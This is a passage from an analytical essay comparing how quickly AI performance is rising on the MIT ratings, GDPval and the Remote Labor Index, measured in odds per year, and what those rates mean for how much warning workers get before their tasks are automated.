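Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because they see several reasons for progress to slow. Developers have already increased the computing power used for leading models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Better algorithms may be getting harder to find, and hardware is approaching physical limits.

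Progress in 2026 makes the term "upper bound" look too strong. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's models were improving roughly linearly on GDPval. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4o (12.5% in May 2024) and GPT-5 (39.0% in August 2025) would have reached about 53% by April 2026. That month, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents are accelerating the company's research, although their performance is still uneven. This effect could outweigh the reasons for a slowdown, even if those reasons are all correct.

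But faster progress on other measures doesn't prove that the models' answers to the MIT tasks improved faster too. Even among benchmarks, progress varies by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record in math. In software engineering, it trails Fable 5.1, 164 to 167.

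A change of pace would matter less to the projected success rate than one might expect, because the rate is already high. These are the results for 90-minute tasks if the pace changed after summer 2025:

| Yearly gain in log-odds | Success at the start of 2030 | Failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half the MIT trend | 86% | 14% |
| The MIT trend | 94% | 6% |
| Twice the MIT trend | 99% | 1% |

The success rates are fairly close, but the failure rates differ by more than a factor of ten. An employer who expects one bad answer in seven will use AI very differently from one who expects one in a hundred. Rating 2026 models on the same task instances would show which row is closest to the actual rate.

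### Comparing the pace in one unit

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing tests with very different scores. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the odds of success, as does a rise from 50% to 75%, though the first is a gain of 2 points and the second a gain of 25. The factor by which the odds grow each year is easier to compare. In the MIT data, it is e^0.411, or about 1.5.

For GDPval, the odds went from 0.143 for GPT-4o to 0.639 for GPT-5, a 4.5-fold increase in 15 months:

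4.5^(12/15) ≈ 3.3 a year

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, according to the Center for AI Safety. The odds of success rose 7.3-fold, a rate of about 20-fold a year.

| Measure | Change | Percentage points a year | Odds multiplied by, each year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MIT ratings, 90-minute tasks | 60% to 71% | 9 | 1.5 |
| GDPval, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 12.5% to 39.0% | 21 | 3.3 |
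| GDPval, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 39.0% to 84.9% | Over 60 | Over 20 |
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% to 15.8% | 20 | 20 |

The Remote Labor Index and the first GDPval results show almost the same pace in percentage points. In odds, the Remote Labor Index improved much faster than GDPval because it started so close to zero. METR's trend, at roughly 5.5 a year, is between the two.

The third row may partly reflect changes in how OpenAI ran or graded the models between releases. Anthropic's models improved more slowly over the same period. Their GDPval scores rose from 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, which means their odds grew at a rate of about ninefold a year.

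The Remote Labor Index figure is the least certain. It starts from only six successful projects, so two or three lucky ones would change it a lot. The 2026 agents also had a much better set-up than the earlier ones. If this alone doubled the odds of success, the rest of the increase would still be about sevenfold a year.

Scores from before the new set-up suggest that it made a difference. GPT-5.2 completed 2.5% of the projects, only two more projects than GPT-5, although its odds of success in GDPval were nearly four times as high. The best agent before the change was Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Cowork app, which completed 4.17%.

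### Why the MIT pace is slower

One possible reason is the low pass mark. If most answers are already usable, the pass rate has less room to rise in percentage points, but this doesn't explain much of the difference in odds.

The MIT data allow a direct check of whether a stricter pass mark makes progress look faster, because the same answers have scores at three quality levels. For a task of median length, the odds of producing a usable answer are about 1.45 times as high for models released in 2025 as for older models. The odds of producing a better-than-average answer are about 1.55 times as high. The stricter pass mark therefore makes progress look slightly faster, but still much slower than it looks on GDPval.

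The answer format is a more likely explanation. Much of the recent progress has been in using tools and working through problems in many steps. An agent on the Remote Labor Index can open its 3D model, find a missing surface and fix it. The MIT models had no tools and could write only 700 words, so a newer model's ability to work for hours would barely show in the results. In GDPval, reasoning effort alone changed GPT-5's score by about six percentage points.

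Developers also train their models for the kind of work in benchmarks. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT, and cite it as one reason benchmark scores can rise faster than AI's usefulness. GDPval's public tasks are an obvious target for such training, while the MIT study covers thousands of ordinary tasks that developers are unlikely to have trained for individually. If this training explains much of the difference between the two rates of improvement, the MIT rate is the better guide to most text work.

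A better set-up can raise a model's score without any change to the model. In an extreme example reported by EconoTimes (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. The puzzles aren't job tasks, but the gap shows how misleading it can be to compare an old model in a poor set-up with a new one in a good set-up. The MIT researchers avoided this problem by testing every model in the same way.

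For workers, better software around a model counts as progress just as a better model does. A freelance animator can lose a commission to a client's AI because of either one. The pace MIT measured is a cleaner measure of how models improve at writing answers, but it leaves out some of the improvements that matter most to employers.

Random errors by raters also make AI's improvement look slower than it is. If AI's true success rate rose from 50% to 80%, its odds of success would quadruple. But if 30% of the verdicts were coin tosses, the measured rate would rise only from 50% to 71%, and the measured odds would grow by a factor of about 2.4. Random errors affect GDPval too, but its graders were chosen much more selectively.

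### How much warning workers would get

A simple way to compare the warnings is to ask how long AI would take to go from succeeding at one task in five to succeeding at four in five. This is a gain of 2.77 in log-odds:

| Odds multiplied by, each year | Source of the pace | Time from 20% to 80% |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1.5 | MIT ratings | 6.7 years |
| 3.3 | GDPval, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 2.3 years |
| 7 | Remote Labor Index, if the new set-up doubled the odds | 17 months |
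| 20 | Remote Labor Index, as published | 11 months |

At the MIT pace, someone could retrain or finish a degree while AI was still improving at her tasks. Mertens and colleagues think workers, firms and governments have several years to adapt, and they note that their pace is slower than in prominent forecasts such as *AI 2027*. At the fastest pace in the table, a student could choose a course when AI failed at most of the work and graduate after AI had learned to do that work.

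These times describe averages, and a worker's own tasks can change faster. Suppose AI succeeds 90% of the time on half of all tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. If its odds of success quadruple on every task, the two rates rise to 97% and 31%, and the average rises to 64%. The odds calculated from the average rise only 1.8-fold. Averaging affects all the measures this way, but the MIT study combines an especially wide range of tasks and raters, so its figure of 1.5 probably understates how quickly the odds rise on a typical task.

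The MIT results show AI improving across most text work at once, so Mertens and colleagues doubt that the common response of moving to text tasks that AI currently does less well will protect workers. A paralegal who switches from summarising documents to drafting contracts might gain a year or two. Moving to work that depends on physical skill or personal contact would probably protect her for longer.

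Employers add a further delay if, as Thompson expects, they wait until AI is cheaper than a person. But people who already use AI can change how they work quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and other OpenAI staff and contractors, found that the number of active users of the company's coding agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

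OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users send three times as many requests to its large reasoning models as they did seven months earlier. Larger gains in GDPval scores go together with faster growth in use of these models. OpenAI has an interest in showing strong demand, and more requests don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. Still, the link with GDPval suggests that some firms respond to better AI within months, so slow adoption may not give their employees much extra time.
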